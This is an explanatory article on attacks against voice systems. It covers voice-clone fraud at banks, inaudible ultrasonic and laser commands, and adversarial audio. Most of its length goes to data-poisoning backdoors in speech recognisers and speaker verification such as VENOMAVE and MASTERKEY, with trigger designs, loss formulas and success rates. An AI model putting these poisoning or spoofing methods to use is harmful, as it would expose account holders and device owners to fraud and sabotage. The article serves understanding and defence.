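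Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A bank in China returned more than €40 million, and investigators found another €13 million in Portugal. Reuters puts the recovered total at about €53 million and the missing sum at about €36 million, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unaccounted for. The next day, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) put the recovered total at €59 million, which would account for the difference. Fraudsters had converted the missing money into cryptocurrency.

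According to Reuters' unnamed sources and Corriere, the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Even if the account is right, it reveals little about how good the clone was. Molesini had already read a message that prepared him for the deal, and the caller was posing as someone he had reason to trust, so a mediocre imitation might have been enough.

Il Giornale points out that the fraudsters didn't have to break into any computer system. They deceived a person, who used his own authority to move the money. The journalist Joseph Cox instead deceived a machine when he used a free AI-generated recording to get into his own Lloyds account. *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023), a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the security executive Rachel Tobac's warning that criminals could do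 the same "without ever needing to interact with the person in real life".

People and verification systems need different protections against fake voices. An executive who doubts a call from a lawyer can hang up and call the lawyer back on a number he already has. A verification system can only apply the checks its designers gave it, so a bank that uses one has to require something besides the voice. Wells Fargo told KQED that a customer's voice alone won't give access to an account.

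In the best-known losses, attackers deceived people. In 2019, a British energy executive sent €220,000 after a call in his German chief executive's cloned voice. Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank cases, of about €24 million and €2 million, which they haven't linked to Fideuram. The public evidence of attacks on verification systems consists mostly of demonstrations like Cox's, but it may understate the problem. Kamel and colleagues note that banks rarely publish their audits, and a bank that had lost money this way would have little reason to announce it.

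### Commands that people cannot hear

A cloned voice played aloud in someone's kitchen would still attract attention. DolphinAttack, developed in 2017 by researchers at Zhejiang University in China, avoided this by hiding spoken commands in ultrasound. People can't hear tones above about 20,000 cycles a second, but a microphone's electronics respond to them, though not quite in proportion to their strength. Two inaudible tones at 30,000 and 31,000 cycles a second therefore also produce a faint signal in the microphone at 1,000, the difference between them, which is within the range of speech. The researchers shaped the ultrasound so that this signal formed a command.

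DolphinAttack requires an ultrasonic loudspeaker close to the target. It worked on 16 devices, with assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, but its longest range was 1.75 metres. In 2019 a team from Japan and the United States disclosed Light Commands, which worked from up to 110 metres away. They varied the brightness of a laser in step with the sound of a command and aimed it at a device's microphone, which responded as if to sound. The beam could pass through a window but needed a clear line of sight. The team used it to open front doors with smart locks and to shop at the owner's expense, which was possible because the devices often required no proof of identity.

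These attacks were carried out on devices that are now old, so they don't show whether an assistant sold in 2026 would respond in the same way. The weakness lies partly in how microphones work, so a software update may not remove it completely. Kamel and colleagues still list ultrasonic commands among current threats, and they suggest filtering out ultrasound and checking the sound against another sensor. An inaudible command remains a difficult way for a burglar to open a door, and it fails if the lock requires a PIN that the burglar doesn't know.

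### Sounds computed to be misheard

Adversarial audio takes a different approach. The attacker starts with an ordinary recording and calculates small changes that lead a model to the wrong answer. Suppose an impostor's recording scores 0.40 against a customer's voiceprint, too low to pass. One second of it is a list of 16,000 numbers. If the attacker has a copy of the model, calculus gives the slope for each number, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if that number grew. The simplest method then moves every number by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the score:

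new value = old value + step × (+1 or −1, the sign of the slope)

The score rises by about the step multiplied by the total size of all the slopes. With 16,000 slopes averaging 0.02 in size and a step of 0.001, on a scale where the loudest possible sound is 1, the rise is 16,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.32, which brings the impostor's score to 0.72. These slopes are invented, but Kamel and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which changes of at most 0.001 reduced a speaker recognition model's accuracy to zero.

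In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made a speech-to-text model output any phrase they chose by altering recordings so slightly that they sounded almost the same. The attack failed when the altered recordings were played through a loudspeaker.

Few attackers have a copy of a bank's model, but they can submit many slightly different recordings and watch how the score changes. An attack called FakeBob succeeded 90.5% of the time this way in 2021, but it needed thousands of attempts for each recording. The limits in Temoshok and colleagues' standard would stop it early. They allow at most five failures in a row before a delay, or ten if the system also checks for fakes, and never more than 100 before the system must switch the biometric off. The standard bans voice, so these limits apply to other biometrics, but a bank could adopt them for its phone line.

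Attackers can also compute the changes on similar models and hope that they carry over. QFA2SR, a 2023 attack, did this against commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure, and succeeded in up to 89.3% of attempts without any trial queries. This result fits poorly with Kamel and colleagues' general conclusion that such attacks are largely infeasible against closed commercial systems. However, 89.3% was the best case, and the attacker must first train a set of stand-in models, which takes substantial resources.

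The harder obstacle is making an attack work when it is played from a loudspeaker into a microphone. Xiao and colleagues' 2025 attack, which can run in real time, succeeded 95.1% of the time with digital files and 50% over the air, according to Kamel and colleagues. Echo, noise and timing errors of less than a millisecond can spoil the small changes that such an attack makes to the audio. Cloned voices work better over the air because the features that make them sound like the target are large. In 2023, one group used no computed noise and instead had people speak through plastic pipes that altered the sound of their voices. The speakers passed as a chosen target 60% of the time and left no digital traces for a detector to find.

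Attackers can also combine methods, using a cloned voice to match the voiceprint and computed changes to the audio to get past the detector. In 2025, Kamel's group reported that such an attack succeeded 82% of the time against systems with both defences. The attack altered frequencies that people can't hear. Telephone lines may cut these out, so the result may not hold for calls to a bank. As of 2026, adversarial audio works well in digital tests but is unreliable when played in a room. Kamel and colleagues rate its practical feasibility as low and that of cloning as high.

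### Changing the model before anyone uses it

Replay, cloning, inaudible commands and adversarial audio all require the attacker to find an input that the finished system handles wrongly. With data poisoning, the attacker changes the system itself before the developer releases the model or, for a corrupted enrolment, before the customer's first verified call.

An attacker who has planted a backdoor only has to produce the trigger, and may need neither a recording of the victim nor any computation at the time of the attack. It is harder to get corrupted data into the training set, which usually takes an insider or access to a source that the developer relies on. For this reason, Kamel and colleagues rate poisoning low for feasibility too.

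Poisoning also weakens defences that work against the other attacks. A detector of generated speech checks whether a recording comes from a live person, so it is not designed to catch a trigger that is a way of speaking or a particular person's natural voice. Testing the finished model on ordinary recordings may also miss the poisoning, because a poisoned model often performs normally on them. The hidden rule stays in the model for as long as people use it.

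Kamel and colleagues suggest that poisoning could make the other attacks easier. If corrupted training data had already shifted the boundary between acceptance and refusal, an attacker might need much smaller changes to get a recording accepted. They found no experiment that tested this on voice authentication.

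## How can poisoned recordings corrupt a spoken-command recogniser?

A spoken-command recogniser learns from thousands of short recordings, each labelled with the word spoken in it. Researchers have poisoned such collections in two ways.

A backdoor attack ties a trigger, such as a tone or birdsong, to a command, and works only when the trigger sounds near the microphone. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker chooses one recording in advance and makes the model mistake it for a different command, while other recordings of the same word are still recognised correctly.

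### A training set with a few wrong answers

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, describe the case in which the attacker controls nothing but the data. The clean training set is a list of N pairs (x, y), where x is a recording and y is its label. The attacker takes a small share γ of the pairs and replaces each one with (G(x), y*). G is whatever the attacker does to the sound, such as mixing in a tone, and y* is the label the attacker wants, called the target. The developer then trains on everything together and looks for the model f with the smallest total loss:

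total loss = sum of loss(f(x), y) over the (1 − γ)N clean pairs + sum of loss(f(G(x)), y*) over the γN poisoned pairs

The developer sees a single list and can't tell which pairs belong to which sum.

The share γ is the poisoning rate. Clean accuracy is the proportion of ordinary test recordings that the poisoned model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the proportion of attack attempts that produce the target. For a backdoor, an attempt usually means one test recording with the trigger added.

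Suppose the trigger is a faint tone and the target is "off". In the poisoned clips, people say "stop", "left" or "yes" with the tone in the background, and every clip is labelled "off". The usual loss for one clip is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. A model that has learned only ordinary speech might give "off" a probability of 1% on these clips, for a loss of 4.6 each. On clean clips it might give the right word 90%, for a loss of 0.105 each. With these invented probabilities, 1,000 poisoned clips in a set of 100,000 would account for about 31% of the total loss, so a small number of wrong labels can have a large effect on training.

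The words can't explain the wrong labels, since the speakers say all sorts of things. The tone can, because it is in every poisoned clip and in none of the clean ones. A simple version of what the model learns would be:

score for "off" = evidence in the speech + w × t

Here t is 1 if the tone is present and 0 if it isn't. Raising w lowers the loss on the poisoned clips and has no effect on the clean ones, where t is 0. Training therefore raises w without changing clean accuracy. A real network spreads the rule over many connections instead of storing it in one number, so the rule is hard to find by inspection.

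Poisoning can also reduce accuracy on clean recordings. On speech emotion recognition, a related task, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports that more poisoning kept raising the attack success rate, but very high poisoning rates badly damaged clean accuracy. A developer would notice that damage, so an attacker has a reason to poison as little as possible.

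A 0.17% poisoning attack can require access to more files than a 1% attack, because a poisoning rate can measure either the share of files or the share of audio time. In a set of 100,000 one-second clips, poisoning 1% of the files means 1,000 clips, or about 17 minutes out of almost 28 hours. The 0.17% figure comes from VENOMAVE, the main experiment on targeted poisoning, and is a share of audio time. In the same set, it would be 170 seconds. VENOMAVE spread the poisoned audio over about 4.5% of the files, which here would mean tampering with about 4,500 clips and changing a few hundredths of a second in each.

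Wrong labels can also expose the attack, because anyone who plays a clip of "stop" labelled "off" will notice the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to recordings of the target word and leaves their correct labels unchanged. Cai and colleagues explain that this works less well because the model can already recognise "off" from the speech without learning the trigger. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) extended the method from models that classify single words to models that interpret whole spoken requests.

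### From audible noise to ultrasound

The first backdoors in neural networks targeted image recognition. In 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues added white pixels to images of handwritten digits and changed their labels, and a network trained on them then misread digits that carried the pixels. The first audio versions copied this method closely. One team mixed background noise into recordings, and another added a pattern designed for images to the spectrogram. People could hear the noise, and the spectrogram pattern is hard to reproduce when the attacker has to play it as sound in a room.

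In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) replaced the noise with a tone slightly too high for people to hear. They made two versions of Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. One version had ten words and 21,312 clips, and the other had thirty words and 58,252 clips. They trained three kinds of network on poisoned copies and repeated every experiment 15 times.

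The main tests, on two convolutional networks, used at most 80 poisoned training clips, or 0.59% of the smaller training set and 0.21% of the larger. Long tones worked well even with 20 poisoned clips. Splitting a short tone into several pulses brought the attack success rate above 99% with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned. A third network, with an attention layer that weighs different moments of the recording, was harder to attack and needed more poisoned clips.

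Poisoning had little effect on ordinary use. The smaller convolutional network recognised 90.13% of clean clips in the ten-word test before poisoning and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. The bigger network had the largest drop, from 95.14% to 93.52% on thirty words, with a lot of variation between runs. An attack is also somewhat harder to notice when the recogniser already gets one word in ten wrong, because its owner is used to mistakes.

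The same 80 poisoned clips worked about equally well in both versions of the data, although they made up almost three times as large a share of the smaller version. The number of poisoned clips may therefore matter more than the poisoning rate, but the evidence is weak because the two versions also differ in how many words the model has to tell apart.

The team then put a poisoned network into a demonstration app on an Android phone and played the tone into the room. With home-cinema speakers, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time at distances up to a metre. With a laptop, it worked reliably only when the phone was right next to it. Both results depended on silence, because speech at normal volume overwhelmed the tone and the phone recognised the word correctly. The tone would therefore make such a phone act on a command when nobody had spoken, but wouldn't turn a spoken "on" into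 "off".

Most speech recognisers can't represent the ultrasonic tones used as triggers. They take 16,000 measurements a second, and capturing a tone requires more than two measurements per cycle, so they lose anything above 8,000 cycles a second. DolphinAttack avoided this problem by exploiting the microphone's electronics. Koffas and colleagues chose not to do this, so they had to convert their recordings to a higher rate.

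These experiments are several years old and used small networks. Zhang, Phan and colleagues' *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) used a trigger quieter than the background noise. In tests on wake words and speaker recognition, it succeeded in more than 98.2% of digital attempts and more than 81.0% of physical ones. Attackers can therefore keep a trigger unnoticed without using ultrasound.

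### Birdsong, rain and sirens

An ultrasonic trigger has to fall at a set place in the recording, according to *FlowMur* (2023), but an attacker in a real room doesn't know when the victim will start speaking. Cong Shi and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by designing triggers that work at any point in the recording. According to Krčo and colleagues, these triggers last less than a second, imitate sounds such as birdsong and footsteps, and had high success rates on both spoken commands and speaker recognition. Shi's team also tested them over the air. A person in the room can hear such a trigger but has no reason to find it suspicious.

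The imitation isn't necessary either. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023; manuscript online only since July 2026) mixed ordinary recordings of rain, whistling and birds from public sources into the training clips. They used 22,384 clips of ten words from Speech Commands and poisoned 5% of the clips. For comparison, they also tried ultrasound, this time at the usual 16,000 measurements a second. The table gives the results for a convolutional network and an LSTM, a network that processes the sound in sequence.

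| Trigger | Success, convolutional | Clean accuracy, convolutional | Success, LSTM | Clean accuracy, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 92.82% | – | 92.94% |
| Rain | 99.22% | 92.24% | 97.74% | 90.78% |
| Whistle | 99.94% | 93.02% | 99.97% | 92.42% |
| Birdsong | 99.38% | 92.95% | 96.13% | 91.18% |
| Ultrasound | 14.58% | 90.88% | 2.45% | 89.54% |

With rain as the trigger, poisoning 2% of the clips was enough for a success rate above 90% on both networks. The clean-label version had to poison 5% of the clips, about 1,000, to pass 90% on the convolutional network, and more than 5% to do so on the LSTM.

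For a physical test, Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang outside, and used those recordings as the poisoned clips. The backdoor still had a high success rate in real surroundings, and the attackers needed no loudspeaker because the cicadas' song was the trigger.

If the target is "off", a user who says "on" while it is raining will switch the device off. An attacker could instead make "none of these" the target, so the device would ignore every command until the rain stopped. In both cases the owner would probably, and reasonably, blame the noise, since rain also makes ordinary recognisers less accurate.

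Xin and colleagues count automatic activation as an advantage, and it does save the attacker from having to be present, but the attacker can't choose when the backdoor activates. One that responds to rain may activate during the developer's own testing or in thousands of homes at once, and either could lead to its discovery. A rare sound such as thunder is less likely to expose the attack, but the attacker may have to wait months for it.

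The same approach works on speech-to-text. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) poisoned Whisper with sounds one might hear in a factory. In each poisoned example, the attackers put the trigger sound before an ordinary recording and a command phrase before its transcript, so the model learned to add words that nobody had said. The phrases included "stop", which would interrupt a robot's work, and "move forward", which could send it somewhere dangerous. The user's own words can still appear in the transcript after the false command.

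*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, October 2026) addresses the accidental activation of backdoors in foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large amounts of speech that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The attacker downloads a public model, retrains it on clean and poisoned recordings, and publishes the altered copy for developers to use, without poisoning the developers' own data. One trigger is a beep followed by a dog's bark, so a dog barking in the street would not set off the backdoor. An adapted transcription model got 81.9% of words wrong when the sounds played in that order, but only 12.5% when the bark came first, close to its normal 11.4%.

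Since this attacker can't know what the model will be used for, there is no target word to aim at. The retraining instead combines two goals:

total loss = loss on clean recordings + κ × distance between the model's output for triggered recordings and one fixed list of numbers

The constant κ sets the weight of the second goal. After this training, the model turns "lights on" and "stop" into nearly the same numbers whenever the trigger is present, so the later stages have almost no information to distinguish them. Performance got much worse on all nine tasks that Yun and colleagues tested, including spoken-command recognition.

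Their test in a real room is one of the more convincing ones because the speech and the trigger, a siren, came from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from the microphone on opposite sides. They played 204 recordings with and without the siren. It raised an ordinary model's word error rate from 15.3% to 24.8% and the backdoored model's from 16.6% to 82.7%, so most of the damage came from the backdoor rather than the noise. While the siren lasts, the assistant ignores a user's correct commands or garbles them into something useless. The attacker can't use this to unlock a door, but might use it to stop someone from calling for help.

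### Changing the voice instead of adding a sound

Everyday sounds are inconspicuous in a room, but someone who checks the training data may find the same birdsong in hundreds of clips. Cai and colleagues therefore altered the speech itself. Their pitch attack raises the whole voice by several semitones, then inserts a short, high-pitched signal at the loudest moment. Raising a sound by n semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so twelve semitones double them. The loud, higher voice masks the added signal. The signal also falls at a different place in each clip, so a search for a repeated sound fails. A filter may remove the signal, but it can't restore the voice's original pitch.

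Their other attack uses timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. The attackers use voice conversion to make the selected clips sound like one particular person, then give them the target label. They can plant several backdoors in the same model by linking one voice to "off" and another to "go". If two of the voices are similar, the model has trouble learning separate rules, and an ordinary user with a similar voice may trigger a backdoor. Cai and colleagues therefore compute a voiceprint for each candidate voice and choose voices whose voiceprints lie far apart.

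Other researchers have built triggers from the rhythm of speech, emotion, substituted speech sounds and effects like those of an electric guitar. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes one such attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with a poisoning rate of 1%. *GDBack* (November 2026) lists audio compression and the echo of a particular room as existing triggers, and adds one based on tiny differences in the timing of different frequencies.

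*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) argues that changes to a whole voice are no longer subtle enough, because a defender can run a pitch tracker or a speaker verification model over the training data to look for clips that sound wrong for their speaker. Its trigger converts only a short stretch of each recording to another person's timbre. The method also trains the network on several backdoors at once, in a way that lets an attacker add new ones later with little extra work.

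Triggers based on changes to the speaker's voice are much harder to use against a stranger than a siren is. An attacker can play a siren while the victim talks, but can't change the victim's timbre as they speak. The attacker has to do the speaking, perhaps through a voice changer, or alter the audio before it reaches the model. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker can do the latter by getting inside a company's service and modifying customers' recordings there. Such an attacker could probably just replace the command, so it isn't clear what the backdoor would add.

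A trigger based on voice or rhythm is more useful when the attacker is the one speaking. The attacker says a harmless word, such as "yes", in that voice or rhythm, and the device carries out "off" or "go". A bystander hears only the harmless word, and the owner may conclude that the device made a mistake.

### VENOMAVE: one recording, no trigger

In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model mistranscribe one particular recording without adding a trigger or otherwise altering the recording. In their running example, the model transcribes a recording of "three eight two" as "three nine two".

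The researchers attacked hybrid recognisers because products such as Alexa used them at the time. In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network estimates which fragment of a word each short slice of sound, called a frame, belongs to. A statistical model then combines the fragments into words. To turn "eight" into "nine", the researchers had to change the network's output for every frame of the "eight", and the new outputs had to follow each other as they would in a real "nine". When they instead picked a possible sequence at random, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 60%.

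The poisoned recordings are genuine recordings of "nine" with correct labels. The attackers add noise to a few frames in each so that, inside the network, those frames surround the frame from the target recording. Φ stands for everything the network does before its last layer, and it turns a frame into a list of numbers. For a target frame t and poisoned frames p₁ to p_k, the attackers adjust the noise to minimise:

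|Φ(t) − average of Φ(p₁), …, Φ(p_k)|² / |Φ(t)|²

Suppose Φ gave only two numbers per frame and the target frame from "eight" were at (2, 3). The attackers might move three frames of "nine" to (1, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 4). The average of those points is (2, 3), so the target lies inside the triangle they form. The network's last layer separates its answers with straight boundaries, and a straight boundary that has all three corners on the "nine" side has the whole triangle on that side. If the network learns to give the three poisoned frames their correct label, "nine", it must also label the target frame "nine".

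The argument holds only while Φ stays the same, but a developer who trains a new model from scratch gets a new Φ. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore trained several stand-in models on the poisoned data, adjusted the noise to suit them, and repeated the process with fresh models until the effect persisted. The attack succeeded in 43.3% of trials with one stand-in model and 86.7% with eight.

Their first dataset contained spoken digits, with 8,623 training recordings lasting 15,254 seconds in total. An average attack altered 25.44 seconds, which is the 0.17%, spread over about 388 recordings. Altering only 6 seconds reduced the success rate to 23.3%, while altering 49 seconds brought no improvement. They then moved to Speech Commands, with 35 words and 105,829 recordings, and altered 0.14% of the training audio. In every trial they trained a complete new model on poisoned data and tested it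 on one target recording, so the numbers of trials are small:

| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One digit, attacker knows the network design and training data | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| One digit, attacker knows neither | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Two digits at once | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Four digits at once | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| One digit, target recording played in a real room | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
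| One command word | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
| One command word, target recording played in a real room | 5 of 15 (33.3%) |
| One command word, different type of recogniser | 4 of 11 (36.4%) |

The attack hardly depended on knowing the developer's data. In the second test, the attackers prepared their poison with recordings of 56 people, and the developer trained on recordings of 56 others. The best over-the-air result, 73.3% in a real room, was for digits. In simulated rooms, success on digits ranged from 33.3% to 73.3% and tended to fall as the echo grew longer. For command words, which are closer to what a voice assistant handles, success in the real room was less than half the rate achieved digitally.

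The last row shows whether poison made for a hybrid recogniser also affects an end-to-end one, in which a single network goes straight from sound to answer. The team tried only the 11 attacks that had already worked on the hybrid system, so the 36.4% success rate applies only to those. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 65%. Many current recognisers, including Whisper, are end-to-end and far larger than anything in these tests, so the transfer result is a better guide to them than the headline figure of over 80%. It doesn't show how well an attack designed for an end-to-end model would work.

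A developer would have little chance of noticing the poisoning. Accuracy on clean digit recordings fell from 98.79% to about 97.8%. The team asked 23 English speakers to write down what they heard in a selection of the poisoned clips, and 87.1% of the answers matched the original label. The noise was audible, though. When the team limited it to keep it closer to the threshold of hearing, the attack's success rate dropped to 43.3%, and listeners did no better at recognising the words. A reviewer who checks only whether the labels are right would therefore pass most of the clips, though listening for odd noises might expose them.

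People who talk to the device would probably never trigger the error, because nobody says a word in exactly the same way twice, and the poisoned models made no more mistakes on other recordings of the attacked digit than on the remaining digits. The attack suits sound played from a file, such as a television advert or a recorded announcement. One pair tested on Speech Commands was "up" and "off". If that attack worked, a household's own "up" would still work normally, but one particular recording of the word would switch the device off. If the chosen recording were a factory's automatic "stop" announcement, a voice-controlled machine that relied on it might keep running.

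## How can poisoned data let a stranger pass speaker verification?

Speaker verification is harder to poison than spoken-command recognition because the victim usually enrols after training. A command recogniser learns the word "off", so an attacker can label poisoned clips "off". But an attacker who wants to get into the account of a bank customer called Maria can't label any clips "Maria", because her voice isn't in the training data. The attacker may not know she is a customer.

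*Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) described this obstacle and presented the first way around it. Verification compares voiceprints, so an attacker doesn't need a label for Maria if poisoning can make the model give another sound a voiceprint close to hers.

Many attacks on "speaker recognition" don't face this obstacle, because researchers test them on speaker identification among people whose recordings were in the training data. *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack triggered by a few hundredths of a second of padding at the end of a recording. The padding made the model name the attacker's chosen speaker in more than 98% of attempts, but that speaker had a label in the training set. Maria has no such label, so the 98% figure does not estimate how often an attacker would get into her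 account.

### A separate tone for each group of voices

The obvious attack, adding the same faint tone to recordings of every training speaker so that the model associates it with all of them, failed when Zhai and colleagues tried it. They explained that training pulls together only the voiceprints that share a label, so a tone that appears under every label is pulled towards many different speakers at once. The model then either learns no link between the tone and the speakers, or moves all the speakers towards the tone and can no longer tell them apart.

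Both outcomes occurred in tests with two models and two speech collections. In three of the four combinations, the tone passed verification for at most 2.5% of enrolled speakers. In the fourth, it passed for 99.5%, but the equal error rate for ordinary speakers rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which a developer would probably notice.

Their solution was to give similar voices the same tone. They used an existing model to compute an average voiceprint for each training speaker, sorted the speakers into 20 groups with similar voiceprints, and added a different tone to each group's recordings. The voiceprints in a group are already close together, so the model can place the tone near all of them without much distortion. Maria's voice probably resembles one of the groups, so the model may accept that group's tone as her voice. The attacker doesn't know which group it is, so they play all 20 tones in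 turn.

With a poisoning rate of 15%, the tones passed verification as 45.0% to 63.5% of enrolled speakers, depending on the model and dataset. Before poisoning, they passed as no more than 4.0%. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three of the tests and by 4.4 points in the fourth.

These rates count an attack as successful if any one tone gets through. A bank that blocks a caller after five failures would stop most attackers before they had played all 20. Guo and colleagues also point out that an attack with 40 tones of six seconds each would last four minutes. Using more groups raised the success rate, but each extra group adds another tone to play.

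The method may also work only on small datasets. Zhai and colleagues used one dataset of 630 speakers and a sample of 500 speakers from a larger dataset. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* that the method failed on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, but they give no success rate.

### The attacker's own voice as the trigger

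In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a model to treat one attacker's voice as a match for anybody's, without using the series of tones. During training, they paired the attacker's recordings with those of other speakers and rewarded the model for giving the pairs a high similarity.

The attacker then passed as 92.0% of enrolled speakers in one collection and 87.4% in another. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker try ten recordings against each person and counted a success if at least one passed. They had used the same ten in training, so the attacker would have to play them back instead of speaking freely. When the model had to accept any recording of the attacker, the success rates were 91.0% and 74.8%.

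This attack requires control of the training process, because the reward for false matches is an extra term in the loss. A company that trains models for other businesses would have that control, but someone who uploads recordings to a public collection would not. The team also tried keeping the normal loss and swapping some of the attacker's recordings into other speakers' sets, which is closer to what someone who can corrupt only the data could do. This never succeeded more than 36.1% of the time, because the normal loss still pushed different speakers apart, including the copies of the attacker's voice labeled with different names.

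### Why an average voice resembles everybody

MASTERKEY, a 2023 attack by Guo and colleagues, aims to produce one short clip of speech that can impersonate as many unseen people as possible. The attacker needs no recordings of the victims and no access to the bank's model. The attack works because a voiceprint in the middle of a large group of voiceprints can be closer to each of the others than they are to one another.

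Suppose that any two people's voiceprints have a cosine similarity of 0.25 and that the acceptance threshold is 0.4. These figures are illustrative. Nobody can pass as anybody else, since 0.25 is too low. Now scale every voiceprint to length 1 and average n of them. To compare the average with one of its members, multiply the two lists and add up the products. The member's product with itself is 1 and its product with each of the others is 0.25, so the result is (1 + 0.25(n − 1)) / n. The squared length of the average happens to be the same number. Dividing by the length therefore leaves a square root:

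similarity of the average to a member = √((1 + 0.25(n − 1)) / n)

For 100 people this is 0.51, and as n grows it approaches √0.25, or 0.5. The average passes the threshold of 0.4 for every member of the group.

Maria isn't in the group, but the average passes as her too. The product of her voice with each member's is 0.25, so its product with the average is also 0.25. Dividing by the length of the average, which is about 0.507 for 100 people, gives a similarity of 0.49. The similarity is lower for smaller groups. An average of ten voices would score 0.44 against Maria, and an average of five would score just under 0.40 and fail.

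In the example, any two people's voiceprints are about 76 degrees apart, but the average voiceprint is only about 60 degrees from each person's. The geometry is roughly that of a half-open umbrella, where each rib makes a smaller angle with the shaft than with a rib on the far side.

Some pairs of real voiceprints are much more alike than others, so a single average matches some customers better than others. The result also depends on the typical similarity between two people's voiceprints, s. The average of a very large group has a similarity of about √s with each person. If s were 0, the average would be useless against Maria. For the average to pass a threshold of 0.75, s would have to be above 0.56.

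Guo and colleagues' own account agrees with this picture. They look for the voiceprint e that has the smallest average distance from the voiceprints c of all the training speakers:

e = the list of numbers that minimises the average of |e − c|

The formula's answer is a central point similar to the average. It would be exactly the average if the formula used squared distances instead of plain ones. When the team later examined a poisoned collection, the poisoned clips lay almost exactly at the average of all its voiceprints.

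The attack starts from the average, and poisoning then trains the model to move the clip even closer to everybody. A central voiceprint helps because it limits the conflict that made Zhai's single tone fail. The model only has to move the clip a moderate distance to match each label, and the clip doesn't pull any speaker's voiceprint far from its normal place.

### MASTERKEY's 53 poisoned models

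The central voiceprint is a list of numbers, which can't be mixed into a set of recordings, so Guo and colleagues used a speech generator to turn it into a voice. This voice can read any sentence, such as "my voice is my password", in a clip about three seconds long. They added clips of the voice to each training speaker's recordings, labeled with that speaker's name. In the scenario they describe, a company downloads the poisoned collection, or a model already trained on it, and uses it in its own service. The attacker then calls, claims to be Maria and plays the clip.

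The researchers started with six public verification models and made 53 poisoned versions by varying the training method, the amount of poison and the sentence. They enrolled the same 310 people in each version, none of whom were in the training data, and tried to pass as each of them, for a total of 16,430 combinations of model and target. They counted a similarity above 0.75 as a success.

The main test used a poisoning rate of 15% and two kinds of training. One rewards the model for matching recordings of the same person, and the other for naming the speaker.

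| Model | Targets passed before poisoning | After poisoning, matching | After poisoning, naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% |

Before poisoning, the clip already passed as 64.1% of people on the ECAPA model, so poisoning added only 7 to 16 percentage points. On these two models, an attacker could get into more than half of the accounts with the clip alone, without poisoning any data. Different people's voiceprints may have been unusually close together in these models, as the example would suggest.

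The threshold may also explain part of this, because Guo and colleagues used 0.75 for all six models. The equal error rates they report come from a separate threshold for each model, so readers can't tell from them how many ordinary strangers would have scored above 0.75. A bank that set a stricter threshold for its own model might admit the clip less often.

Poisoning also made some of the models less accurate at ordinary speaker verification. D-Vector's equal error rate rose from 4.75% to 5.67% when it was trained to match recordings and to 10.6% when it was trained to name speakers. ECAPA's rose from 5.56% to 9.63% and 12.4%, respectively. A developer who compared the model before and after training would see these increases but might attribute them to poor data.

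### How much poison, how many speakers and what kind of line

In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report a success rate of around 50% with only 3% of the data poisoned, but results varied greatly between models. For D-Vector, the success rate was 100% when 15% of the data was poisoned and 0% when less than 9% was. With 1% poisoned, ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the clip for about 40% of targets, up from 4.7% and 0% before poisoning. The low-poison results for VGG-M are no evidence that the poisoning worked, because its success rate fell as low as 43%, below the 52.2% it had without poisoning.

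The number of poisoned speakers also mattered. In a separate test, the team enrolled 921 people in another model and poisoned it with recordings of 100 to 500 other people, always keeping poisoned clips at 15% of the audio.

| Speakers in the poisoned set | Enrolled people the clip passed as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 (22%) |
| 200 | 245 of 921 (27%) |
| 300 | 862 of 921 (94%) |
| 400 | 921 of 921 (100%) |
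| 500 | 921 of 921 (100%) |

A larger set of public speakers is more likely to contain somebody who sounds like Maria. An unseen person's closest match had an average similarity of about 0.5 among 100 public speakers and above 0.7 among 900. If the set contains a close match for Maria, a clip that passes as nearly all the public speakers will probably pass as her too. An attacker who contributes recordings of a few dozen people to a much bigger collection would be much less likely to succeed. On D-Vector, the attack failed completely when fewer than 75% of the speakers had poisoned recordings, although other models were less sensitive to this percentage.

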